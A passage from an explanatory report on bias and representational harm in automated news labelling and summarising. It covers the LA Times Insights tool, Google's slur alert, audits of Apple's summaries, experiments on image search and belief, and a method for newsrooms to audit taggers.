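Arellano also defended the sentence. He first responded that the "AI actually got that right", because people in Orange County, where Anaheim is, had been minimising the 1920s Klan ever since. In a follow-up column on 7 March, he printed the sentence with its last four words in italics. He argued that it only described how other people played down the Klan, which was the point of his own column. But he called the other two notes "wildly out of context", according to Michael Davis's account for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

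Arellano was right that the sentence was accurate, but his critics had a good case against how the page presented it. The sentence appeared under a heading for views that differed from the column's. If the column complained that local people minimise the Klan, then Insights had presented evidence for Arellano's argument as an argument against it. People at the newspaper had chosen the heading in advance for every opinion piece, and here it made an accurate sentence look like a case for the Klan. The Present Age, a newsletter, conceded that the sentence was "not technically wrong" but objected to offering the Klan a devil's advocate at all.

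Insights seems to have been built on the assumption that every opinion piece has a respectable opposing view. CLIP had a similar fault when it had to label a face with one of 21 phrases and could not leave it unlabelled. An editor would see at once that a column about a tax proposal needs an opposing view far more than a column about a racist organisation does.

Whether the note was a representational harm depends on how one reads it. Softening the record of a group that tried to keep others subordinate would meet Katzman and colleagues' definition. Liu and colleagues' test for erasure requires a historical pattern that makes the omission matter, and the column described one, the local habit of minimising the Klan. It is harder to show that the note played down the Klan's racism, because the note ends by criticising such minimising. The heading and the missing rebuttal are better evidence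 that it did than the wording of the note's sentence.

### Political labels and the unlaunched "bias meter"

Insights also placed each opinion piece on a five-step scale from left to right. In an example from Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), it gave the label "center-left" to a column by Matt K. Lewis, which argued that callousness was central to the second Trump administration. It gave a centrist label to a piece by the conservative commentator Scott Jennings about President Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires, although the piece had right-leaning talking points. The opposing view it wrote for Jennings's piece omitted Trump's threat to withhold federal aid from the city. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not have revealed that omission.

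AllSides, a company that sells political ratings of news, compared its own ratings with the labels on 33 of the newspaper's articles. It rated more than a third of them further left than Insights had. AllSides concluded that Insights made the newspaper look more balanced than it was, and attributed this to a left-wing bias in AI. But Insights had also placed Jennings nearer the centre than critics thought accurate, so it may have labelled articles from both sides as too close to the centre. AllSides did not publish how many of the 33 it rated further right than Insights had, which would help to show whether this was the case. AllSides also has a commercial interest, because it worked with the newspaper until February 2025 on a rating system that Insights did not use.

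Mariel Garza, the newspaper's former editorials editor, thought the labels could offend writers by sorting them into simple categories. Her complaint is fair, but a wrong political label is usually not a representational harm.

Many reports confused Insights with a "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had wanted, which would have resembled the ratings that AllSides displays. CNN reported that he had launched one alongside Insights. TheWrap later corrected its story to make clear that the newspaper never launched the meter. "Thank God there is no real bias meter," Becerra told the staff meeting. The confusion is understandable because Insights did give readers a political rating, but only on opinion pieces. The newspaper was still using it in April 2025.

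### A slur as the topic of a news alert

On 22 February 2026, at the British Academy of Film and Television Arts (BAFTA) awards, Tourette's syndrome campaigner John Davidson shouted the N-word while two Black actors, Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, were presenting. The shout was an involuntary tic. Google then sent phone users an alert that linked to a Hollywood Reporter article about the fallout. Below the link were the words "See more on", followed by the slur spelled out in full (TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for 'Sinners' News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026)).

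Google apologised and removed the alert from people's phones. It is unclear how many had received it. The company said its systems had "recognised a euphemism for an offensive term on several web pages" and mistakenly put the term itself into the alert (Mediaweek's *Google apologises for news alert about BAFTAs racial slur*). Its safety filters failed to stop the alert. Google added that the error "did not involve AI".

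The entertainment news site Deadline first described the alert as AI-generated, then added a clarification after hearing from Google (The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word*). Other descriptions kept the mistake. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in which software writes the entries. Its entry *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* calls the alert AI-generated and classifies it as an AI incident on that basis. The software put the story in the wrong category because the early coverage was wrong.

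The alert is a case of automated labelling whether or not Google's system counts as AI, because software chose the topic label after "See more on" and attached it to a news article. JSTOR's topics also came from matching words against a list, without a classifier trained on examples. Google said its alert systems were designed to "accurately characterise content from across the web" (The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage*), which describes any labelling system well.

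Google did not explain the matching in more detail. The system probably treats different phrases for one thing as a single topic, so that someone following "POTUS" also gets stories about "the president". Library catalogues do this with cross-references, which since 2021 have led readers from "Illegal aliens" to the newer headings. Google's system apparently went in the opposite direction, from the polite phrase to the offensive one. The match was correct in meaning, because the euphemism stands for that word. But people use the euphemism to avoid the word, and a table of equivalent phrases cannot record that.

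Presenting a slur as a subject to follow is demeaning, most of all to the Black readers who received the alert. The alert also made the slur the topic of a story about Davidson, the two actors and BAFTA's handling of the evening. Liz Courquet-Lesaulnier asked who was responsible in *If It Wasn't AI, Who Put the N-Word in Google's Push Alert?* Google's account suggests that nobody chose the word for this alert, just as nobody chose "blacks" for the Fox News article, but people did decide to let software write alerts without anyone reading them first.

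This error should have been much easier to prevent than the Insights note about the Klan. A working filter that compared each alert with a short list of slurs would have caught it. The note contained no forbidden words, so no list of them would have stopped it.

### Which details a summary keeps

Researchers can test whether a summarising system treats groups differently by giving it the same story with only the group changed. *HALF* (2025), a collection of fairness tests for language models, includes such a test for news summaries, which Steen and Markert designed in 2024. The test changes every first name, pronoun and gendered title in real newswire articles to produce a male and a female version of each. This gives 683 pairs of articles, and the model summarises each article in one sentence. An unbiased model should name the main character in both versions and add no gendered content that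 is irrelevant to the story.

A summary can show bias by adding a detail or by choosing a slant. *AdvSumm* (2025) proposes a training method to reduce both problems. It tests for added nationalities by changing only the names in biographical articles. If a model then describes someone as French only because the name sounds French, the added word is easy to find. To test for slant, *AdvSumm* uses left, right and centre reports of the same event, with a neutral summary for comparison. Slant is harder to measure because it can be spread over a whole paragraph.

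The most useful test of a widely used product concerns Apple's notification summaries, which had a poor record with news. In December 2024 the feature produced a false headline, attributed to BBC News, that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself (MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024)). Apple reportedly disabled the summaries the next month (AI Incident Database's *Apple Intelligence*) and brought them back for news apps in test versions of iOS 26 (heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*). The Mangione headline and a more recent mistake at the New York Times were ordinary errors that lowered no group's standing. The Times printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation (Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*).

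*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, reports a test of Apple's model on 200 generated news stories in which the main character's ethnicity varied. The model mentioned the character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White, 64% when the character was Black and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. The gap between White and Hispanic or Asian characters is too large to be an accident of sampling. The smaller gap between White and Black characters could be due to chance, depending on how many versions of each story the group ran.

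The model treated White as the default, which needs no mention, and other ethnicities as news. This is a mild form of an old newspaper habit. In a story about a burglary, mentioning only the Hispanic suspect's ethnicity encourages a stereotype. Leaving out ethnicity is often right in a short summary, but a rule to delete it everywhere would be a poor fix. In a story about discrimination, dropping the victim's ethnicity would do more harm than keeping it.

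AI Forensics also tested how the model handled ambiguous texts. In an invented example, "The doctor called the nurse because she was late", either person could be the one who was late. Across 70,000 texts about people at work that were ambiguous in this way, 77% of the summaries settled on one profession, and 67% of those, or about half of all the summaries, followed gender stereotypes. If each text offered two professions, a model that ignored stereotypes would still match them about half the time it chose, so the right baseline for the 67% is 50%. In another 900 ambiguous social scenes, the model invented a connection 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions, or about 97, were stereotypical.

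AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* pointed out that the testers had made their texts vague on purpose. That is a reasonable objection to treating these figures as error rates for everyday messages. It matters less for the news stories, which apparently stated the person's ethnicity. But real reports seldom mention that someone is white, so Apple's model would rarely have that word to omit.

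AI Forensics accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. It therefore tested the model that people's phones were using, but not the alerts that news publishers were sending them. The model is small, with about three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Apple has since announced newer models for iOS 27 (Notebookcheck's *Apple's new Siri was explicitly commanded to prevent AI identity and bias* (2026)), and the audit's figures do not apply to them.

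Larger models would not necessarily do better. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined how several openly available language models summarise people's accounts of their own lives, and psychologists read some of the results. The summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and identified self-awareness as a value much less often for Black men. They also altered men's expressions of emotion more than women's, which surprised the researchers. Larger models were sometimes more biased when they had to interpret a story in their own words. The tests used life stories rather than news, and real people's lives differ in more ways than race and gender. *HALF* avoids this last problem by using matched articles.

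*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tested four widely used language models for political neutrality by having them summarise news, and for ideological bias by having them classify the stance of news items. The models showed different types of bias even though developers had trained them to be impartial. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) evaluated political bias in summaries that combine several news articles, and its title suggests that larger models do not necessarily do better. Both results are relevant to a newspaper that wants to label viewpoints as Insights did, though neither shows that a model lowers a social group's standing.

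### Imagined readers and real headlines

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment on race and news. Four small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5) took on personas and reported how headlines made them feel in those roles. The twelve personas covered every combination of race (Asian, Black or White), sex (male or female) and age (25 or 60). Each model rated 300 false and 300 true headlines as every persona, once without a label and once with a label stating that the headline was confirmed false or true.

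The models had to choose from fixed options on six scales, including anger, mood, fear and confidence. For anger, the options were "calm", "neutral" and "angry". Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers ran every question six times, with the options in a different order each time, and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed.

They compared the groups with odds ratios. If $p_B$ is the chance that a Black persona gets a rating of neutral or better, and $p_W$ is the same chance for a White persona, then

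$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_B/(1-p_B)}{p_W/(1-p_W)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the Black persona is rated more negatively. On headlines that had nothing to do with race, the median ratio was 0.59. At that ratio, if a White persona had a 50% chance of a neutral or better rating, a Black persona would have about a 37% chance. Some of the largest gaps were for anger. After the models were told that a headline was false, the ratio was 0.144 for GPT and 0.094 for Nemotron. If the White persona's chance were again 50%, the Black persona's would be about 13% with GPT and 9% with Nemotron.

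The study's main result is that Black personas got more negative ratings than White ones in 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons. There were 96 comparisons in all, covering four models, six scales and four kinds of headline, so this result leaves out the 12 that were not statistically significant.

| Black personas compared with White personas | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Significantly more negative | 82 |
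| Significantly less negative | 2 |
| No significant difference | 8 |
| Too unreliable to interpret | 4 |

The 96 comparisons reuse the same headlines and models, so they are not separate pieces of evidence, but the pattern is still very strong. Both reversals and all four unreliable results came from Claude after it was told that a headline was false. On four of the six scales, Claude's ratings were then nearly the same for everyone, leaving little difference to measure. Asian and female personas also mostly got more negative ratings than White and male ones. The results for age were mixed and sometimes favoured the older personas.

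Justified concern about particular subjects explains little of the difference in the models' ratings. A headline about police violence might well trouble a Black reader more, so two of the researchers marked the headlines that concerned race, immigration or policing, without knowing which headlines were true. They found 42 among the 600. On the other 558, the ratings were still significantly more negative for Black personas in 80 of 92 comparisons, and the typical gap was about the same size as on those 42 (0.59 against 0.61). However, the study has no ratings by real people, so it does not show how closely any of the personas resembles an actual reader.

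Telling the models whether a headline was true did not consistently reduce the gap between Black and White personas. When headlines were labelled false, the gap widened on five of the six scales for GPT and on three for Nemotron. It narrowed or reversed for Claude, and Llama's results depended on how the researchers measured the gap. Publishers that attach fact-checks to stories therefore cannot rely on accurate labels to make a model treat imagined readers alike.

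The models chose "angry" more often for an imagined Black man than for an imagined white man. This looks like stereotyping, and AlDahoul and colleagues note that it resembles the old stereotype of Black people as angry. But the models had been told to role-play, not to summarise or label a news story, and the researchers used them through an online service for developers rather than through a news product. The results are most relevant to a company that tells a model to write news for, or in the voice of, a reader of a stated race. A closer test for ordinary news descriptions would give a model versions of one story that differ only in the race of the people involved, and compare the emotions it attributes to them.

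## Whether labels change beliefs, and whether the harm depends on it

AlDahoul and colleagues measured how language models react to headlines when playing imagined readers, not how real readers react. Much of the evidence on labelling also lacks measurements of real readers' reactions. An audit can show that software labelled a story about anti-Asian discrimination "blacks", or a congresswoman "girl", without providing evidence that anyone thought worse of Asian Americans or women afterwards.

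How much this gap matters depends on what makes a representation harmful. One view is that a demeaning label does harm by changing what people believe about a group or how they treat it. Another is that demeaning or erasing a group wrongs its members, or harms them directly, whatever anyone else comes to believe.

### Harm through other people's beliefs

A strict version of the argument from belief has two premises and a conclusion:

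1. A group's standing consists of how people regard and treat its members.
2. A label can damage that standing only by making someone regard or treat them worse, or by keeping an existing prejudice alive.
3. A label that does neither causes no representational harm.

Katzman and colleagues accept something close to the first premise, writing that image taggers can affect people's beliefs and attitudes about social groups, "and thus the standings of those groups within society". They do not say that this is the only way to cause harm, so they stop short of the strict conclusion.

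The argument is hard to test because it includes the claim that labels can keep a prejudice alive. If an experiment finds that a label changed nobody's mind, the label may have been harmless, or it may have helped sustain an existing prejudice.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, also locate the harm in people's minds, though not only in those of onlookers. They define a representational harm as a change in someone's thoughts, feelings or emotions that could result in harm to an individual. Nearly all the existing definitions they surveyed pointed to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They object that behaviour is only a symptom, and that these definitions leave out how exposure to a biased output leads to bad conduct, as if people simply believed whatever a machine told them.

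One example is a loan applicant who gets the loan even though software rated them a credit risk. The applicant has lost no money but may now think less of themselves. Other examples include people who consider fewer careers because of a stereotype or suffer stress from trying to disprove one. Katzman and colleagues would not count one applicant's lowered self-regard as a representational harm, because they define such harms as harms to groups.

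Chien and Danks also argue that some unfavourable associations are not wrong. Describing less-educated people as less creditworthy may reflect the economy accurately and help a government that wants to widen access to credit. Applying their definition therefore requires evidence of what an output did to someone, which a list of offensive outputs does not provide.

### Demeaning as a wrong in itself

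People can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. A man who secretly reads a friend's diary, learns nothing of interest and never mentions it has still wronged the friend. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) argue that scholars of algorithms have conflated harms and wrongs, and that distinguishing them would help designers and policymakers.

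Applied to labels, the argument would be that people are owed respect whether or not anyone notices a lapse, and that labelling a person as an animal denies them that respect, so the label wrongs them even if nobody believes it. Someone who accepts this does not need an experiment on readers to show that the person was wronged, but "representational harm" is then a slightly misleading name for the wrong.

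Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, take a position between these. They build on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying something is also doing something. For example, saying "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, which may have the effect that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does with words, like making the request, and the harm as an effect, like the salt being passed. They note that image tags can count as generated language too.

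Their argument for harm without a change of belief runs as follows:

1. Some outputs present a harmful social hierarchy as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or deny that a group within it exists.
2. Producing such an output cements the hierarchy further, at the moment of production.
3. Cementing a harmful hierarchy is a representational harm.
4. The harm therefore occurs whether or not anyone's beliefs change, though changed beliefs and hurt feelings may be further effects.

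To cause representational harm, a statement must support a social hierarchy rather than just mention one. "Gay people don't belong here" supports a hierarchy, whereas "Gay people may experience discrimination" only brings one to mind. This distinction is useful for news because journalists have to be able to report prejudice without being accused of spreading it.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Corvi and colleagues hold that the meaning of an output depends on how a person interprets it, because they do not want to attribute intentions to software. But if a label has no meaning until somebody reads it, it is hard to see how it could reinforce a hierarchy before then. This problem hardly arises with a chatbot, whose user reads each answer at once, but an automated tagger may label a million archive photographs that nobody opens for years.

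### A label that only an engineer sees

In Google's internal tests, its Nest camera reportedly mistook some Black people for animals. Suppose a single engineer saw one such label, recognised it as a fault and deleted it.

If harm requires a change in how people regard or treat Black people, this label caused none as long as the engineer's attitudes stayed the same. It may have prevented harm by exposing the fault. Under Chien and Danks's definition, the label also caused no harm unless it affected the engineer. A Black engineer might well find it distressing, and that distress would count as harm.

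Corvi and colleagues' framework supports two answers. If producing a label is enough to cause harm, the harm occurred when the camera produced it. If the label's meaning depends on interpretation, the engineer's reading matters, and the engineer took the label as a malfunction rather than a claim about anyone.

Anyone who thinks the label is a wrong in itself has to say who committed it. A company can disrespect people in a way a camera cannot, for instance by not caring whether its product works for Black customers. But that disrespect would have wronged them even if the test had happened to go well, so the label is only evidence of the wrong.

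The case favours the view that harm requires an effect on somebody, but not the narrower view that the effect must be on other people's opinion of the group. Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled him and a friend "gorillas" in his own photo collection. On the narrower view, there was no harm until he told people about it, which seems plainly wrong.

Deleting the label also makes the engineer's case mild. Readers don't see an advertising safety rating either, but it can cost a publisher money without changing anyone's mind.

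### Experiments with image searches

Researchers have mostly tested the effect on belief with pages of image search results. These experiments are relevant to labelling because tags help determine which pictures a search returns.

In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, reported an experiment with American online workers, who estimated the share of women in various jobs. Two weeks later the researchers showed them image results for the same jobs, with the balance of men and women altered, and asked again. The results fitted this equation, in which every quantity is a share between 0 and 1:

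$$\text{later estimate}\approx0.074+0.070\times\text{women in results}+0.803\times\text{first estimate}$$

Someone who first guessed 50% would on average say about 49% after seeing a page with 25% women, and about 53% after seeing a page with 75% women. The effect is small, but it came from one page. The account of the experiment omits the number of participants.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found much larger effects with jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They showed 130 people pages of pictures with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers of each. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They chose a woman 31% of the time after the mostly male pages and 58% after the balanced ones. Participants also chose between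 photographs of a male and a female job candidate, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after the balanced pages.

The balanced pages changed participants' judgements, but the mostly male pages hardly did, because participants had assumed from the start that these workers were men. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pages shifted judgements towards men, and mostly female pages produced a larger shift towards women. A third experiment, with 128 people, found the same result.

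In *Finding the white male*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024) found a similar effect for politicians. They ran two online experiments in which search results showed too few women or non-white politicians. Voters who saw these results underestimated the groups' presence in politics by roughly 10 percentage points. Those who underestimated it also tended to think candidates from these groups were less able to win.

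All these experiments mainly measured people's estimates of how common a group is in some role. Pictures are poor evidence of this, but they are evidence, and someone who knows nothing about perukers isn't prejudiced for learning from pictures of them. Believing that few women cut gems is also different from believing that women are worth less. The choice of job candidate comes closest to unfair treatment, but the job was imaginary and participants knew only what the candidates looked like.

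### Pictures and news text

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, ran the experiment closest to news. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. Each participant searched for 22 occupations, looking for either pictures in Google Images or written descriptions in Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

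Ratings by people who had searched for pictures were on average 0.06 further from zero, in either direction, than those in each of the other two groups. Some differences were much larger. People who had read news text rated "model" at −0.32, while those who had seen pictures rated it at −0.62. The experiment replicated an earlier one by the same team, which had no control group.

News text made almost no difference on average (0.001). One likely reason is that a sentence about a doctor need not mention the doctor's sex, whereas a photograph nearly always shows it. But participants who had chosen text that did specify a gender still gave weaker ratings (0.35) than those who had chosen gendered pictures (0.41).

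News text may still have an effect. The statistical test ruled out only differences of 0.11 or more between the text and control groups, and the effect of pictures was smaller than that. In addition, participants read descriptions of occupations, not stories about crime or protest, where racial stereotypes might matter more.

Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants a timed word-sorting test meant to detect associations that people do not report. The picture group associated men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did, and still did three days later. The researchers call these results suggestive because scores on this test were less stable across their two studies.

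### Wrong tags that hurt without persuading

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested wrong tags directly in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. They mocked up search pages for an imaginary phone's photo album. On some pages, a search for "oven" wrongly returned pictures of women, as if a tagger had labelled those pictures "oven". Other pages showed the same error with pictures of men, or with an object that has no stereotype attached, such as a bowl.

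They randomly assigned 600 people to these pages and then measured their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour towards women and men. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant differences. To test behaviour, they had participants tag and caption pictures, as crowd workers do to produce training examples.

The same kinds of mistake did bother people. Wang and colleagues asked 100 people in one study and 300 in another to rate how harmful each mistake felt, on a scale from 0 to 9. The second study used a wider range of objects and asked about feelings such as shame and distress. The table gives the average extra harm people reported from mistakes that fit a stereotype.

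| Compared with | Participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mistakes | 100 | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Neutral mistakes | 300 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Mistakes that go against a stereotype | 100 | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Mistakes that go against a stereotype | 300 | +0.25 | −0.34 |

The difference was modest, at a point or less on a ten-point scale, and asking directly about harm may prompt people to report some. Still, women consistently rated the stereotypical mistakes as worse. The 600-person experiment found no measurable change in other people's beliefs, so the evidence for representational harm comes from the two smaller studies and depends on counting the feelings of the people described.

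Reported distress alone cannot determine what counts as a harm, however. The negative figure in the last row means that men were more upset by mistakes that went against a stereotype, particularly when the tagger wrongly labelled a man with lipstick or other things people wear. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of this distress reflects anxiety about manhood or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give it less weight. That is a reasonable judgement, but it requires someone to decide which distress is justified. The idea of an unjust hierarchy, which Katzman and colleagues rely on, is one way to decide.

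Researchers also cannot safely guess which tags people will find stereotypical. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people about 80 everyday objects. More than half of those asked linked handbags with women and neckties with men. Nobody linked keyboards with either sex, although earlier researchers had treated a link between keyboards and men as a stereotype. People who agreed about an object often disagreed about the reason. Their explanations for linking cats with women ranged from "cat lady" to the use of "cougar" for a woman.

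The lack of an effect on belief is consistent with Vlasceanu and Amodio's findings. Their participants had no settled idea of what a peruker looks like, whereas everyone in Wang and colleagues' experiment already knew the stereotype about women and kitchens. Kay and colleagues found a small effect for familiar jobs, which fits the same pattern. If this pattern holds for news, a label should matter most when readers know little about the group, such as a religious minority they have never met or a movement that is new to them. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the effects of familiar stereotypes are too slow and diffuse for a short experiment to detect, and recommend following people over long periods.

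None of these experiments put a topic label on a news article. In a direct test, which would be fairly cheap, researchers could show randomly chosen readers the Fox News article with the label "blacks", with an accurate label or with no label, and then ask whom the article was about and how common anti-Asian discrimination is. Readers seldom see topic labels, but a wrong label would change which stories a search returns, so a second test should vary the search results.

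### The proposed feedback loop

Vlasceanu and Amodio propose a cycle in which social inequality biases what software shows, the biased outputs shape what people think and do, and people's choices preserve the inequality. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a similar cycle in politics. In a news version of this cycle, labels would affect which stories and pictures journalists find, and therefore what they publish, and the published material would enter the training corpus of the next classifier.

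There is fairly good evidence that outputs follow existing inequality. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in each country's main language and compared the share of men in the results with a national index of gender inequality. The correlation was 0.47 across 37 countries and 0.50 across 52 countries three months later. In August 2023 Rohrbach and colleagues searched for members of parliament in 56 countries and found that women were under-represented and that their share of the pictures correlated moderately with their share of seats. These are correlations, and countries differ in many other ways, but the pattern appeared repeatedly in a public product.

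The experiments above support the idea that pictures change beliefs, at least in the short term, but there is less evidence that those beliefs then affect the content people produce. Kay and colleagues found that people choosing a picture of a worker for a business presentation tended to pick someone of the sex that predominates in that job. A picture editor with the same habit would make published photographs more stereotyped than the available ones. But this was an existing preference, not one that search results had created, and Wang and colleagues found no change in how people tagged or captioned pictures after seeing stereotypical mistakes. None of these studies observed journalists, and there is only hearsay that some small publishers reworded stories to get past advertisers' keyword lists.

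Published news becomes training data, as the New York Times classifier shows. Guilbeault and colleagues also found that news sites were among the main sources of the pictures in Google's results, after personal blogs and businesses. It remains conjecture that a bias passes through every step and comes back larger, and none of these researchers followed a single bias through the whole cycle.

A loop can also be real and still add little. Suppose that search results would under-represent women by *g* points without any feedback. People absorb a share *k* of the gap they see, and a share *m* of their changed belief carries over into the next round of pictures and labels. If this continues, the gap settles at

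$$G=\frac{g}{1-km}$$

Kay and colleagues estimated that women would make up about 45% of Google's 2013 image results for a job held equally by women and men, a gap of five points. If *k* is 0.07, as in their experiment, and *m* is 1, the gap grows only to about 5.4 points. If years of exposure raised *k* to 0.5, the gap would double to ten points. The formula is a simplification, but it shows why the lack of long-term studies matters. The loop could be trivial or serious depending on the value of *k* after years of exposure, which none of these experiments measured.

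Labels can also shape training data without affecting any reader's beliefs. GPT-4o's labels trained the network that sorted television news, and Perspective's scores filtered the training data of language models. In such cases, a label that only an engineer sees can still do harm later if the engineer leaves it in the data used to train the next model.

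## Finding and correcting harmful labels

An engineer who notices a harmful label can delete it before it becomes training data for the next model. It is harder to find harmful labels nobody has noticed, and to change the system so it stops producing them.

### Five ways to test a news tagger

Katzman and colleagues sorted the published methods for measuring unfairness in image taggers into five families, all of which also work for text. Suppose a regional newspaper uses a tagger trained on its own archive from 1995 to 2010, and its editors suspect that the tagger treats Muslims unfairly. The table applies each family to this example.

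| Family | What the auditors do | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Look for labels and pairings that they have decided in advance are unacceptable | The vocabulary has "churches" but not "mosques", and two reports of mosque charity dinners have the label "terrorism" |
| Distribution | Compare how often different groups get a label | 9% of articles mentioning mosques have the label "terrorism", against 2% of those mentioning churches |
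| Performance | Read the articles and compare error rates | Among articles that are not about terrorism, 4% of those mentioning mosques wrongly get the label, against 1% of those mentioning churches |
| Perturbation | Change one thing in an article and score it again | Replacing "church" with "mosque" in a report about a leaking roof raises the "terrorism" score from 0.03 to 0.22 |
| Internals | Examine the numbers that the classifier computes on the way to a score | The numbers for articles about mosques are close to those for articles about bombings |

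Each method has a weakness. An incidence test detects only the harms that auditors thought to look for, and Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every harmful pairing in advance. The gap found by the distribution test may reflect accurate labels, since the newspaper may have covered several terrorist attacks on mosques. A performance test avoids this problem, but it assumes that every article has a correct label. Swapping words isolates a cause, but it can produce an article that no reporter would write, such as a story about a mosque's Christmas fair. An internals test can reveal an association that never changes a label.

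A clear result can still indicate more than one kind of harm. The raised "terrorism" score suggests stereotyping, because it ties ordinary religious life to violence. But if the website shows only three labels per article and "terrorism" replaces "religion", the same score also causes erasing, because a search for religious news no longer finds the article about the mosque.

Katzman and colleagues show that each of the five families can measure all four types of harm. An incidence test of a vocabulary could find racial categories (reifying), a slur (demeaning), or a label for the Bible but none for the Quran (erasing). In one of their examples, an image tagger appears to label everyone's gender perfectly. It would pass a performance test, but nobody can reliably tell gender from appearance, so the perfect score is a sign of reifying. They recommend using several methods and stating which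 harm each is meant to detect.

In their work on image captions, Wang and colleagues propose comparing the stages of a system to find where a harm begins. The newspaper could compare its staff's old labels with the tagger's labels for the same articles. If staff had also put "terrorism" on reports of charity dinners, the tagger learned this from their labels. If they had not, the classifier or its word vectors introduced the error.

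A single accuracy figure doesn't show which groups are most affected by labelling errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose one IPTC topic for each newspaper article. The model's choices agreed with the majority of human labellers 77% of the time on average. That may be good enough for counting broad topics, but the figure would be the same whether the disagreements were spread evenly or fell mostly on stories about minorities.

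### An audit a newsroom could run

Auditors should begin by writing down the harm they suspect, for example that the tagger stereotypes Muslims by labelling articles about ordinary religious life "terrorism". They can then use it to decide which articles to collect and what counts as a failure. If they look for "bias" in general, they may end up with a list of odd labels and no way to rank them.

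The articles should be recent. Bhargava and colleagues advise newsrooms to test a system on contemporary content before adopting it, particularly on subjects that are sensitive for their audiences. For the invented tagger, the auditors could collect three months of articles that mention mosques, imams or Muslim organisations, and a similar set about churches. They should add articles from Muslim newspapers and websites, whose writers may use different words. Bhargava and colleagues used the Mapping Black Media directory to find outlets serving Black communities.

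Next, the auditors vary the wording. They swap one group for another to test for prejudice, and change only the group's name, for example to an abbreviation or the term that members prefer, to test for an outdated vocabulary. They should then count the errors again at several thresholds. At 0.2, the tagger might wrongly label 40 of 1,000 articles about mosques. At 0.4, it might mislabel only ten but miss half the reports of real attacks on mosques.

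Finally, people have to read the mislabelled articles. Bhargava and colleagues' reader summarised each article, noted its story type, judged whether it presented a Black person or community, checked whether it used the words "black" or "blacks", and copied out key quotations. A newsroom could follow much the same procedure, but it would be better to have two people read each article independently, at least one of them from the group in question, and to record their disagreements.

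Missing labels take the most reading to find. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10,000 articles a year, and its tagger correctly labels 100 of them "Islam" but misses another 100. A random sample of 100 unlabelled articles would contain one of the missed articles on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Searching where missed articles are likely to be, such as among the religion reporter's work, is much quicker, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole site.

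Some newsrooms also use taggers to audit their own journalism. *A Case Study in an A.I.-Assisted Content Audit* (Bhargava, Hadjis and Heckman, 2024) examined whether The Scope, a Boston news outlet focused on under-represented communities, was living up to its mission. The study combined topic labels with software that extracts names and quotations. If a tagger tends to miss stories about a community, such an audit will wrongly suggest that the outlet neglects that community, so the tagger needs testing first.

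### How many articles are enough

Suppose the auditors read 20 randomly chosen articles about mosques and find no wrong labels. If the tagger mislabels a share *p* of all such articles, the chance of finding no errors in 20 is $(1-p)^{20}$. At a failure rate of 5%, 36% of such audits would find nothing wrong.

The usual way to express the remaining doubt is to find the failure rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

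$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.139$$

If a sample of 20 articles contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. A larger sample with no failures would lower that upper limit.

| Articles read, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
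| 300 | 1.0% |

These limits assume that the articles are a random sample and largely independent, so ten newspapers' versions of the same agency report do not count as ten articles.

A small sample is more useful when it does contain a failure, because one is enough to prove that the fault exists.

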